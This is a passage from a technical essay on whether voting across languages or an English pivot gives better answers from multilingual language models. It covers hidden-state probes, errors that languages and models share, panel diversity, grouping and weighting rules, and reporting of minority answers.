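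The instructions were in English, which might have encouraged the preference, but French instructions produced a very similar pattern. Gemma 3 favored English most, and Qwen 3 showed almost no bias. Qwen 3 was also more accurate when both captions were in the same language, averaging 67% against Gemma 3's 55%. Choosing a different model may therefore reduce dominance more than any change to the voting rule. Russian fared badly in the document study but was one of the less disadvantaged languages here, so a designer couldn't measure a model's preferences on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

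### English inside the model

A major language could also dominate before the model writes any answer. If a model asked to reason in French and German mostly reasons internally in something close to English, its French and German answers may just repeat its English one. Researchers study this by examining the model's hidden states.

Which language appears dominant in a model's hidden states depends on the kind of probe used. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied two kinds to the same hidden states. One converts an intermediate state directly into words, as if the model had stopped there, and identifies their language. The other compares the state with those the model typically produces when it reads each language. The first kind generally found more English than the second, and the two often identified different languages as dominant.

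The lean towards English also varies between models. When Llama 2 translated between two languages other than English, English words often remained likely candidates in its intermediate layers. This happened less in Aya 23 and least in Apertus, two models with more multilingual training. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes don't reveal a single internal language. They can't say which probe is more accurate, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. The models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

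*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hidden states for high-resource languages were closer to the English ones than those for low-resource languages, and interprets this as a sign of an English-centred path. If so, the languages with the best individual answers would also be the least independent of English. But similar hidden states don't prove that two languages will make the same mistakes, and the false answers that Ifergan and colleagues planted in small models often didn't carry over to other languages. Measuring how often the final answers in different languages are wrong on the same questions is simpler and more useful for a designer.

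### What voting across models suggests

Voting across models is only an analogy for voting across languages, but it shows how much shared mistakes can reduce a majority vote's accuracy. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

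At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but guessing inflates this figure, as it does on GPQA. With four options per question, 15 random guessers would reach 98.7%. The researchers take the 98.4% to mean that the group as a whole knows the answers.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average, but it makes sense only for someone who doesn't know which model is best. The same is true of voting across languages. In the maths tests by Zhang and colleagues, the vote greatly improved answers for Swahili speakers but made them worse for English speakers, who already had the strongest language.

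Choosing a more varied panel helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together. Two replies with similar phrasing and structure take up less space when compressed as one file. They removed the part of this similarity that came from length and the mix of characters, then used the rest to select varied panels of five models.

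Across ten tests, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels without this selection. They gave 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6, and had no majority on the rest. The selection therefore avoided about one wrong answer in ten without adding models. Selecting panels whose replies differed in meaning avoided fewer. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of models or developers poorly predicts whether the models will fail together, and the same may be true of the number of languages. Their method needs only a model's replies, so researchers could adapt it to languages, although text in different scripts would compress badly together even if the reasoning were identical.

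### Grouping, equal weights and minority answers

Giving a group of similar languages a single vote stops five similar languages from outvoting two different ones, but it can lower accuracy. Suppose five European languages always agree and are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while Swahili and Japanese are each right 60% of the time, independently. If every language has its own vote, the European answer always wins, and the result is right 80% of the time. If the European languages share one vote, the result is right only 74% of the time. If Swahili and Japanese were also right 80% of the time, the grouped vote would be right 90% of the time. When Swahili and Japanese are equally accurate, grouping improves the result only if each is right more than two thirds of the time.

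The designer also has to decide how to group the languages. If Swahili and Japanese shared a "non-European" group, the seven-language vote would tie one to one. Measured agreement is a better basis for groups than geography or language family. In the caption study, Manea and colleagues measured how closely the models' choices in different languages matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When both captions were in the same language, agreement with English was 0.87 for German, 0.84 for Arabic, 0.79 for Czech and 0.64 for Azerbaijani. A European group would include Czech and exclude Arabic, although Arabic was closer to English. These figures also include cases where both languages were right, so a designer should look at mistakes separately.

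A designer could avoid fixed groups by giving each language less weight the more its errors match those of the others. Kohli tried this with models instead of languages. The method recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to shared errors on one test but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Equal weights are simple and don't require anyone to rank languages. They prevent a designer from giving English extra votes, but they still count nearly identical answers in English, German and French as three separate votes. They work best after the designer has chosen languages in which the model makes different mistakes.

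If the system reports the minority answer, the designer doesn't have to get the weights exactly right. It could report that the model answered A in five languages and B in Swahili and Japanese, with the reasons for both. With a fixed set of languages and the same counting program, every user would get the same report, apart from translation errors and random variation. For the paternity-test dilemma, users would learn that the model's verdict depends on the language, which neither a pivot nor an ordinary vote reveals. For a factual question, the report could make a plain error look like a serious alternative, as it would with Llama's tendency to answer "true" in Korean.

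A program should report conflicts, because models often don't mention them on their own. In the study by Östling and Kurfalı, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers about the longest texts and in none about the shortest. The prompt had asked for only a name, but models still didn't mention most conflicts in a smaller test without that instruction. The models used little or no reasoning and might do better with more.

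### Dominance by design

Supporters of voting reply to all these objections that reasoning only in English makes English dominant by design. Even a badly chosen vote can overrule English when enough other languages disagree with it, which is impossible when the model reasons only in English. Soegeng and colleagues also warn that prompting in English often brings a Western bias.

Supporters of the English pivot can answer that everyone at least knows which language determines the result, and that a developer who finds a bias has one place to correct it. If five European languages always agree, a vote gives the same answer as the pivot while appearing to have consulted Swahili and Japanese speakers. A developer can check for this by counting how often the combined answer matches English, and how often it matches Swahili, on questions where the languages disagree. Removing one language at a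 time and recounting the votes would also show which languages ever change the result.

Results from Soegeng and colleagues give some support to both sides. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B did better in the local language on questions about Spain, Mexico and South Korea. In the other 11 places where the local language wasn't English, it did better in English, even though the questions were about local life. On questions about Ethiopia, it scored 40.7% in English and 4.2% in Amharic. Giving Amharic an equal vote in this model would mostly add wrong answers, including for Amharic speakers.

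Moral questions have no accuracy scores to guide how much weight each language gets. If a model condemns the wealthy parents in five European languages and supports them in Swahili and Japanese, its accuracy on other subjects can't show which verdict to choose. The choice of languages and groups then partly determines whose moral outlook users receive. If the designer publishes that choice, users can at least object to it specifically.
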